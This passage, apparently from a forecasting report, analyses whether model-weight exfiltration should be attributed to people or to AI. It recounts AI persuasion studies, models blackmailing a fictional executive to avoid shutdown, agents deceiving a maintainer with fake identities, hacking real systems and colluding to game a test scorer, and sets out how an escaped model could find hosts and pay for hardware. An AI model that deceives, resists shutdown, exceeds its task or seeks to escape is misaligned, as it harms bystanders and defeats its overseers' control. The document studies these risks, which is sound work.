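One difficulty is that current models can give more reasons than most people will check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about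 eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters.

In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

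The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

An engineer who works with a model for weeks can check what it tells her, which the participants had little time to do. If she has had that chance, supporters of the last-choice rule can fairly call her choice informed. That description is harder to defend if the model makes dozens of claims in one evening and urges her to act before morning, even if every claim is true.

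The aim rule is hard to apply when the model's arguments are true, because a model can change someone's mind without trying to. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, tested a version of the AI that had no instruction to persuade and could only provide relevant facts and counterarguments. The study reports that this version still reduced belief by 11.6 points, and that the data were about nine times as likely if removing the instruction made no difference as if it did. So a resolver can't conclude that the model was trying to persuade the engineer just because she changed her mind. She may have asked whether the company planned to delete the model, received an honest answer and decided for herself what to do.

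Ward and colleagues' test for intention helps here. If the model would have stopped arguing once a copy of it was running outside, it was using the argument to get that copy. Otherwise, it was probably just answering the insider's questions.

### From opinions to weights

Hidden persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single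 open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That protection is weaker inside an AI developer, where some employees talk to models all day for work. Those who test how a model reacts to being replaced discuss its future with it as part of the test.

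Neither experiment shows how often an insider would copy weights for a model. No participant had to break a rule, deceive an employer or risk prison, and the most anyone could give up was £1. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants had volunteered for such conversations and were talking to strangers. An engineer might trust a familiar model more than a stranger, but she also has training and colleagues to warn her. Both experiments also set the AI up to persuade, so they measure its ability but not whether a model would try this unprompted.

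*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power found in studies hasn't appeared in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. He also describes the worry that an AI that can't act in the world by itself could convince people to act for it.

His evidence is less reassuring about weight exfiltration than about elections, because an election depends on many people and an exfiltration may need only one. Suppose each of 200 employees with access has an independent 1% chance of giving in to a model's persistent persuasion. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 such employees, it is about 18%. The 1% is invented, and an average shift in opinion on economic policy doesn't help estimate it, because the risk depends on how the most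 susceptible employee would react.

Persuasion also doesn't have to last to cause an exfiltration. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically after ten months for most of the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading matters less for weight theft than for elections, where voters have time to drift back before they vote. An engineer who changes her mind a week after copying the weights can't undo the copy.

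### Lies and false identities

People in the debating experiments were bad at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

This makes it even harder to apply the broad version of the last-choice rule, which counts any decisive lie. If a model made 37 claims to the engineer and five were false, no one can say with much confidence whether the other 32 would have been enough to persuade the engineer. Under the narrow version, the resolver only needs to check whether any of the five concerned the files or where they were going.

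Impersonation exposes a gap in the narrow version, though. Suppose the model writes to the engineer as her manager and tells her to send the weights to an outside company's server for testing. She knows what the files are and where they are going, but she wrongly believes her manager approved the transfer, so she thinks she is doing her job. If the fine print requires only that she know the contents and the destination, the event counts as human-caused, even though she had no reason to refuse. The law would treat her as an innocent agent, like the nurse with the poison. A question writer can close the gap by also requiring that the insider knew the transfer was unauthorised.

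The result changes if the model poses as a human campaigner who thinks all AI models should be public, and the engineer leaks the weights to help. She is wrong about who is asking but knows that she is taking her employer's weights without permission. This counts as a human leak under the last-choice rule and an AI leak under the aim rule. The false identity is good evidence that the model was aiming for the leak, because a model that was merely answering questions would not need one.

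Supporters of the aim rule can add that she might have refused if she had known who wanted the weights and why. Research on political persuasion gives this some support. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The most effective form of disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested, but a simple label did little. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. A general warning may therefore help an insider much less than seeing what the model is trying to get her to do.

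### The Mythos 5 maintainer incident

In July 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to the *Incident Report* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 4 August. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a challenge on a simulated network, given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

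AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent broke out of its test environment.

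SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a bystander, Texas student Sinan Can Demir, helped raise the alarm by warning the maintainer about the code. Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion after a second invented user joined in to support the first. He then tested the code and confirmed that he had been right.

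The incident resembles an attempt to manipulate an insider, because the agent needed action from someone with authority and tried to get it through deception. It differs in that no model weights were involved and the agent wanted the maintainer to let something in rather than out.

If the maintainer had believed the fake users and approved the code, both rules would have attributed the result to the AI. He wouldn't have known what he was approving, and no earlier human instruction covered it, since AISI had set a challenge on a simulated network and never told the agent to deceive anyone. The aim rule gives the same answer because AISI wanted the challenge solved but would have rejected the means. The rules would have given different answers only if the maintainer had recognised the code as malicious and approved it anyway to end the argument. Under the last-choice rule, the approval would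 then have counted as his choice.

AISI couldn't establish when the agent believed it was acting on real people and when it believed it was in a fictional test. The task was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent sometimes went out of bounds even with the right instructions.

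A follow-up by AISI (2026) in October examined how alignment failures had contributed. Its findings, as summarised in Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, weaken the innocent explanation. Mythos 5 continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no part in the test, and it often acknowledged that it could harm them, but it also frequently treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning. When Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays measure how consistently one model behaved in one situation, not the chance that a model would deceive its developer's own staff to get its weights out.

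### Threats

An insider who is threatened knows what she is doing, so under the last-choice rule the classification depends on whether she acted freely. In English criminal law, the defence of duress generally requires a threat of death or serious injury. Under that standard, an engineer who copied the weights because a model had threatened to expose her affair would be a human cause. Most people would find that odd in a question about AI escapes. A question writer could set a lower threshold, such as a threat of serious harm to someone's safety, livelihood or reputation.

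The wording should also distinguish threats from warnings. "Management will delete me tonight" is a warning about what someone else will do, and if it is true, it belongs with the true arguments. "I will send these messages to your husband tonight" is a threat because the model controls whether it happens.

The best-known evidence on AI threats comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies and gave them access to email. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

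The executive was fictional, and Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect its goal. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. The experiment shows that models from 2025 could produce threats without anyone asking for them. It doesn't show whether a real executive would have given in, or how the models of late 2026 would behave. The blackmail was also meant to stop a shutdown, which the executive could have done by taking no action. Persuading an insider to copy weights is a larger request, because the insider has to take the files and then live with having done it.

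Under the aim rule, the seriousness of the threat doesn't matter. Even a threat that most people would ignore is evidence that the model was trying to get the copy, and if the insider acted because of it, the event counts as AI-caused.

### Emotional attachment

In 2022, long before models could run complex operations by themselves, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became an advocate for one. He had been testing the company's conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language when he came to believe that it was sentient. He took his case to managers and then to the press, and published conversations in which LaMDA described a fear of being switched off. He also said that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home. Google rejected his claims, put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and later dismissed him.

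Lemoine didn't copy any weights. If he had, it would have counted as a human leak under the last-choice rule, because he knew what LaMDA was and nobody had forced him. The aim rule would probably have given the same result, because there is no good evidence that LaMDA was trying to get a copy of itself outside Google. It asked for a lawyer in conversations about its rights and feelings. Although LaMDA's words prompted Lemoine's belief and his campaign, both were his own.

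The answer under the aim rule would be different for a model that cultivated attachment in order to escape. It might become warmer whenever an engineer mentioned her access to the weights, discourage her from talking to colleagues, and bring up its deletion when she was lonely. If it behaved this way only with employees who could copy the weights, that would be strong evidence that it aimed to escape.

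Under the last-choice rule, this is still a human leak if she knew what she was copying. That fits the ruling in *Field*, where the affection was also fake. A model could therefore spend months preparing an insider to leak the weights, and the loss would not be counted as AI-caused.

Widening the rule to exclude choices made out of attachment would create a different problem, because people become attached to products that companies design to be friendly. An employee might take a retired model's weights simply because she misses the model, and calling that an AI escape would be a mistake under either rule.

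### Messages, knowledge and earlier plans

The most useful evidence in a real case would be the complete, dated messages between the insider and the model. They would show who first mentioned copying the weights, whether the model raised it again after the insider changed the subject, and whether the model lied or made threats. Messages to other employees matter too, because if the model approached six people in the same way and five refused, the sixth person's agreement looks much more like the result of the model's effort than of her own plan. Excerpts could be badly misleading, because a model's offer to help with a leak reads very differently if the insider had asked for that help the day before.

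To apply the last-choice rule, the resolver also needs to know whether the insider understood, when she made the copy, that the files were weights, that they were leaving the company and that no one had authorised this. File names, warnings on her screen and her own notes could help to establish what she knew. Her later account is weaker evidence, since blaming the model may reduce her punishment.

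Whether she already wanted to act matters mainly for the aim rule. A draft resignation letter about making the weights public, written before she first used the model, would point to a human aim even if the model later encouraged her. When a defendant claims entrapment, US courts similarly ask whether that person was already disposed to commit the crime before government agents suggested it. But a grievance alone doesn't show that she planned to act, and a model looking for help would have good reason to choose an engineer with a grievance.

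## Is an AI agent still a tool when humans started the operation?

When an AI persuades an insider to take the weights, a person carries out the AI's idea. When a person starts the operation and an AI carries it out, the person may not have planned how the weights leave, or even known about it until afterwards.

Some people hold that the agents are tools, however capable they are, because people launched them, gave them a goal and could have left them switched off. On this view, it doesn't matter how much of the work the agents do. A guided missile flies itself, but we attribute the strike to the people who launched it. Others answer that a missile doesn't pick its own target or keep going after recognizing that the people who launched it would object. If agents do these things, calling them tools hides how often AI systems do serious harm that nobody asked for, which many forecasters want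 to know.

Real incidents support both sides, depending on how much people specified in advance. In some, people chose the crime and left the work to agents, while in others they set a lawful task and the agents chose the crime, or they gave the agents false information about where the agents were running. No developer has reported losing a frontier model's weights in any of these incidents, so each verdict below is for a hypothetical version in which the stolen files were weights.

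### When people choose the crime

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. People picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to attacking, and made the final decisions about which data to take.

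The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how responsible it was. If an operation takes 1,000 actions and people perform five of them, the AI has done 99.5% of the work by that count, but those five may include choosing the victim and deciding what to steal. If the files had been model weights, the event would have counted as human-caused under both the last-choice rule, because a person knowingly approved taking them, and the aim rule, because the spies wanted them. The group had also told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security company, so Claude's position was roughly like that of the nurse in the legal example who thinks the poison is medicine.

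The people behind a second operation specified much less. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, they sent their full instructions to a decoy, run by the security company Symantec, that looked like an unprotected AI model. The instructions told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps and without asking anyone for approval. At ten seconds a step, that would take more than eleven days. The decoy recorded the instructions but didn't carry them out, so they are evidence of what the operators wanted but not of what an agent would have done.

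Suppose such an agent had found a developer's weights and copied them. As with the gang that asks for whatever is valuable, the theft counts as the operators' under the aim rule, but the last-choice rule is harder to apply. An order to steal whatever turns up, without further approval, is sensibly read as covering any weights the agent finds. Otherwise, thieves could get their own thefts classified as AI escapes by giving vaguer instructions and checking on their agents less often.

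The Symantec case also involves a different kind of theft. The operators meant to run their agent on strangers' models at the strangers' expense, which would not require taking the weights. A forecasting question about "stolen models" therefore has to specify that the weight files must be taken.

Misuse of this general kind is common enough that Anthropic regularly publishes reports on it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas of harm over about eight months. Descriptions of such operations often emphasise the AI. For example, the security company Bitsight mentions JADEPUFFER, an extortion operation that another company, Sysdig, judged to be driven by an AI agent. A resolver could conclude from this that an AI agent carried out the operation, but a person may still have started it to get the ransom.

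### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access.

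The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that the agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

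Some of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident counts 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them found a way to exchange messages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the exercises they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Agents also found a way to access the internet.

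On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them with the others. The next day the agents began breaking into the company's systems. About 700 agents eventually took part, with a few assigning jobs to the rest. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 production servers and gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure. They had also taken credentials, four private code repositories, and private data from a test similar to ExploitGym. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

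In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents' motive was to obtain solutions to the test. According to METR's investigators, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the right flags, which they had worked out from public information about ExploitGym, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained in the wrong way.

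To check this, METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that its staff didn't inspect these classifications closely. The difference hardly matters for a resolver, because agents with either motive were pursuing a score on a test that people had set. The attack didn't help their scores, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

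### A bad setup or a choice by the agents

The argument that the agents were still tools is stronger here than it first appears. OpenAI gave the agents their goal, and some of the exercises it set had no legitimate solution. It had also unintentionally rewarded similar cheating during training. Its staff also missed warnings. In late May, one team noticed agents messaging each other and reaching the internet, and on 27 June the on-call staff advised that a suspicious test run didn't have to stop.

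The best evidence for the argument is an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. It gave models the same kind of exercise with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. In some comparisons, their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. If the setup makes that much difference, it is natural to hold the people who chose it responsible.

On the other side, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as dangerous and says "that no human directed" them. METR found that many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because its exercise was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few agents refused to join, which shows that other courses of action were open, although over 90% of the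 agents that had been exchanging messages for several hours before the attack took part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

Some agents also gave up on the task that people had set them. To get results that would help other agents, they ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercises, and several crashed their runs this way. A tool that serves its user's goal shouldn't do that. A defender of the tool argument can reply that OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other settings, and that the agents wrongly carried the habit over to this one. This is a plausible explanation of the behaviour, but nobody had asked these agents to cooperate, let alone to sacrifice their exercises.

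The setup explains why so many agents misbehaved, but it doesn't show that a person chose the break-in. Human employees also steal more when supervision is poor, and we still attribute the theft to the employee. The factor of 100 shows only that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on circumstances, as most people's does. The break-in was the agents' doing under both the last-choice rule and the aim rule, because no person knowingly decided on it and OpenAI would plainly have refused if an agent had asked.

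METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of its analysis, and agents had altered small parts of some records. These problems could affect the counts of agents and motives. They are unlikely to overturn the finding that the agents weren't following human orders to attack Hugging Face, because OpenAI had strong reason to look for such orders and found none.

### If the agents had taken weights

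Neither OpenAI nor METR lists weights among the things the agents took. OpenAI's technical report says the company locked down the research model's weights in response, but not whether the agents could have reached them. That omission matters because on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for security tools. METR's investigation covered events up to 13 July and excluded the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The absence of any report of stolen weights is some evidence that none left, but a direct statement from OpenAI would be much better evidence.

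Suppose the scorer had been an AI model with its weights in a private Hugging Face repository, and the agents had copied the weights to practise fooling it. The last-choice rule would attribute the exfiltration to the AI, since no person approved it and no instruction covered it. The aim rule would too, at least if people who set a task are responsible only for means they asked for or would have accepted.

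This still wouldn't be *self*-exfiltration, because the agents would have taken another model's weights, and they would have had no further use for them after the test. A question about whether "an AI" will exfiltrate weights would resolve Yes, but a question about whether a model will exfiltrate itself would resolve No. The event would also fail the control rule unless the copied model kept running without depending on people. Researchers worried about misalignment would learn that agents will steal weights to improve a test score, but much less about whether a model would try to keep a copy of itself out of its developer's reach.

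If the agents had copied their own weights to an outside machine to keep working after the test ended, the first two rules would still lead to the same verdicts, but the event would now be a self-exfiltration. The agents' motive could be just as narrow as before. Question writers who want to count only cases where a model seeks its own survival would have to say so, and they would then exclude the kind of escape that the Hugging Face incident makes easiest to imagine.

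### Agents that people had misinformed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' task was to find a flag by breaking into another machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the models could look. But they could reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

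Each of the three incidents involved a different model, and the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of the four, and it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
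- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it thought the date shown on the systems, in 2026, proved that someone had staged them.
- A research model that Anthropic was testing scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise, it stopped.

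Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a low rate that still matters because large developers run so many tests. Six was also an undercount: SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic later found a case from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in a batch of records that the first search had missed. Meta has disclosed a case of its own, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*.

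If the research model had copied a company's model weights before it realised that the company was real, the loss would be hard to blame on anyone's choice. In cases of innocent agency, someone else usually knew the truth, as the man with the poison did. Here the people who gave the model false information believed it too, like a doctor who hands a nurse a bottle that the factory mislabelled. The model was doing what people had asked of it in the world they had described, but a resolver who applied the aim rule mechanically could still attribute the theft to the AI, because Anthropic would plainly have refused to let a model steal from a real company. The loss is best described as an accident, and a question about AI escapes shouldn't count it.

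The classification changes once a model recognises that its target is real. Opus 4.7 then had the information it needed to stop. If it had then copied weights, both rules would attribute the loss to the AI, because its instructions were to attack a simulated company. Anthropic interprets the behaviour more mildly, saying that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal and that the models that continued did so because they thought the real system was part of the challenge. This explanation fits the two runs in which Opus 4.7 reasoned that way. It is less convincing for the other two, where Anthropic describes the model recognising a real system but doesn't mention such reasoning.

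Mythos 5 falls somewhere in between. It seems to have sincerely believed that nothing was real, but for poor reasons, and Anthropic thinks the lengths it went to fell short of good behaviour regardless. An engineer who approves a transfer without reading the request poses the same problem. The loss of weights would be an accident if only actual knowledge counts, but it would be attributed to the AI if it is enough that the model should have known. A resolver who applies the second standard to engineers should probably apply it to models too.

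Anthropic concluded in July that these incidents were closer to a failure of the test setup than to a failure of alignment, but its response covered both possibilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company temporarily paused some training and some of its cybersecurity tests. A developer can prepare for both explanations at once, but whoever resolves a forecasting question with a single verdict has to choose one.

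### Is "outside the scope of instructions" a workable line?

A question writer who wants to separate tools from agents might count an event as AI-caused if agents took weights "outside the scope of their instructions". This criterion works well for the Hugging Face incident, where the instructions allowed one method and many agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. It also works for the espionage campaign, where people decided what Claude would take. Other cases show that the criterion needs some qualifications.

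The question has to specify whose instructions it means, and the instructions of the person who set the task make more sense than the developer's rules. Anthropic forbids people to use Claude for espionage, and the spies ordered it anyway. If the developer's rules defined the scope, every successful misuse of a model would count as AI-caused.

Instructions often don't cover the act in question. Anthropic's test prompt, for example, neither allowed nor ruled out targets beyond the exercise. Read literally, such a prompt permits anything that helps with the task. As under the aim rule, it is better to ask what the person who gave the instructions would have accepted. What people do afterwards can be evidence of this. OpenAI shut down the tests, told Hugging Face and locked the research model away, which suggests it would not have accepted what happened. If a gang found weights among the data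 its agents had stolen and offered them for sale, that would show it welcomed them. But this evidence is easy to fake, since a company that had secretly benefited from a theft would also express shock.

Very broad instructions create the opposite problem, because hardly anything falls outside them. Supporters of the agent argument can object that classifying the result as human ignores the many choices the agent made over 100,000 unsupervised steps, but the operators chose to delegate those choices. Even so, their order would not have covered the agent using some of the hijacked computers to run a copy of itself for its own purposes, because people who order thefts for profit aren't asking for that.

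Agents can also give instructions to one another. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real systems. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it now had authorisation. If such messages counted as instructions, a group of agents could bring anything within scope by approving each other's plans. Only permission that traces back to a person should count. Approval that an agent wins by deceiving a person, as Mythos 5 tried to do with the software maintainer, shouldn't count either.

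Fine print that deals with these cases might read:

An AI agent acted outside its instructions if two conditions are met. First, the person who set its task had not asked for the weights or for valuable files in general. Second, that person had ruled out what the agent did, or the agent had clear evidence that it was not part of the task. Permission does not count if it came from another AI system or if an AI system obtained it by deception.

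The table applies this wording and the two rules to the incidents, supposing in each case that the agents had copied model weights.

| Incident | What people specified | Last-choice rule | Aim rule | Outside instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Targets and which data to take | Human | Human | No |
| Symantec's agent | Kinds of theft, but no victims | Human, if a general order to steal covers weights | Human | No |
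| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A lawful test with one permitted method | AI | AI | Yes |
| Claude research model, before it recognised a real target | A break-in that everyone believed was simulated | Accident | Accident | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7, after it recognised a real target | The same | AI | AI | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | AI only if it should have known | AI only if it should have known | Yes, if the evidence it dismissed was clear |

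The wording gives the same answer as both rules in every row, so a question writer could use it without first choosing between them. It doesn't fully separate human causes from AI causes, because "No" covers both a theft that people ordered and an accident. A question about human theft would need its own condition, such as that a person asked for the files or knowingly kept them.

Most of the remaining disputes would be about what counts as "clear evidence". A resolver could look at what the agent had seen by the time it copied the weights and ask whether a competent person with the same information would have stopped. For Mythos 5, Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that the package site was real. The competent-person standard doesn't depend on what the model believed, but it assumes that a model that misreads obvious signs is as concerning as one that reads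 them correctly and carries on. A researcher studying whether models knowingly defy people would want to record the two cases separately.

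## Does human hosting make an escaped model's survival a human act?

An escaped model needs a machine to run on, and nearly every machine has an owner. In the volunteer-host case, the owners get involved only after the weights have left, so their choices can't change who caused the exfiltration. But people disagree about whether a model that volunteers keep running has persisted autonomously.

One view is that a model kept running by human hosts hasn't survived on its own. If the hosts lose interest, the model stops, so its survival mostly shows that some people want it around, which could be just as true of a model that can't do anything for itself. The other view is that recruiting help is one way of persisting, just as a fugitive hidden by friends is still at large. The model has to find suitable people and win them over. Supporters add that no model survives entirely without people, since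 even one that pays for its own servers depends on a hosting company and a power company.

An escaped model with money can easily replace a commercial host, because it can rent from another cloud company if the first closes its account. A model that relies on one willing person may have nobody else to ask if that person changes their mind. The most important fact about a host is therefore whether the model could replace it by its own efforts.

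### Five kinds of host

Suppose a model has escaped unaided and is now running on someone else's machine. The table applies three of the rules to the model's survival instead of its escape. Control here means that people who know about the model can shut down every copy.

| Host | Last-choice rule | Aim rule | Control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the model is there | AI | AI | Autonomous |
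| Knows, and takes the model's money | Human | AI | Autonomous only if copies exist beyond the host's reach |
| Believes in its cause | Human | AI | The same |
| Wants to use it | Human | Human, if it does the host's work | The same |
| Restarts it after a shutdown | Human | Human, unless the model arranged it | The same |

Under the separate-record rule, the resolver writes "person" beside the hosting step in all five cases. The entry is useful only if the resolver also records what the host knew and why they helped.

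An unwitting host might be a university laboratory with a server that nobody checks. Nobody there has made any choice about the model, so both views can accept that it has persisted by itself.

Paid hosts are harder to classify. A developer who goes by Sigil has built an agent called the automaton, which is meant to pay for its own computer: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The automaton hasn't escaped, but an escaped model could rent a machine in the same way. If the company renting out the machine never asks who its customer is, the last-choice rule attributes the model's survival to the AI. If the company finds out and keeps taking the money, the rule attributes it to a human, even though the model has done the same thing in both cases. The rule works better for exfiltration, because there the person making the choice was supposed to protect the weights, while a hosting company has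 no such duty.

Believers and users may do the same things for different reasons. A believer pays for machines because she thinks the model deserves to survive. The model was already seeking survival before she met it, so the aim rule attributes its survival to the AI. A user runs the model because it writes good code. He would delete it if something better came out, so its survival is a by-product of his work. If a hundred believers each run a copy, none of them can end the model's survival alone, but they could end it by agreeing to stop together.

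The case for calling survival a human act is strongest when a person restarts a model that is no longer running anywhere. Suppose the police shut down every running copy, and a month later someone who had saved the weights starts the model again. The model did nothing during that month. But if it had planned for this by leaving that person a copy and asking them to start it if it ever stopped responding, the aim rule attributes the restart to the AI.

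A host can also be involved before the escape. If a stranger merely offers a machine and the model then decides to leave, the exfiltration still counts as AI-caused under the last-choice rule. If the stranger tells the model to copy itself to his machine and it obeys, the event is human-caused because his instruction covered taking the weights.

### How much hardware a host needs

Whether a host could fail to notice a model depends partly on the model's size. The memory that the weights take up is

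number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. Large models usually run on specialized chips called accelerators. A common type has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 13 of them. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the minimum to seven accelerators, usually with some loss of quality, and using two bytes raises it to 25.

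The table compares this with two smaller models at one byte per parameter. The rent figures use a round, illustrative rate of $2 per accelerator per hour.

| Parameters | Memory for weights | 80 GB accelerators | Rent per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 1 | $336 |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 2 | $672 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 13 | $4,368 |

The smaller models are about as easy to host as the table suggests. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB accelerator and a 122-billion-parameter model on two. In one test, the 27-billion-parameter model copied itself to three more machines in turn, with no human help after the first prompt.

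Those machines represented the computers of hosts who don't know what they are running, but they were easier to use than real ones would be. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* notes that the test machines had weak defences and that the researchers told the agents which ones to target. Outside a test, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips by itself.

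A small model could therefore plausibly run on one neglected machine in a laboratory. A trillion-parameter model needs a cluster, and few owners of 13 accelerators fail to monitor them. Its most likely unknowing host is a cloud company that rents out machines without checking what runs on them, or a large organisation with poor monitoring. The model could spread itself over many smaller machines, but it would run more slowly and more owners could notice it.

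People who keep a model running out of goodwill would face the same costs. One enthusiast could pay to run the smallest model in the table. Running the largest would cost a hundred volunteers about $44 a week each, and somebody would have to collect the money. Investigators would probably find such a group more easily than a single sympathiser.

A model could try to earn the rent instead. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that made about $200 in one week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, which isn't enough to rent even one accelerator at the assumed price. In April 2026, they found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long, and cited a benchmark of freelance projects on which even leading agents had success rates as low as 2.5%. Newer models can probably earn more, but one that has just escaped may still need donors until it has an income.

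### What people have done with leaked models and chatbot characters

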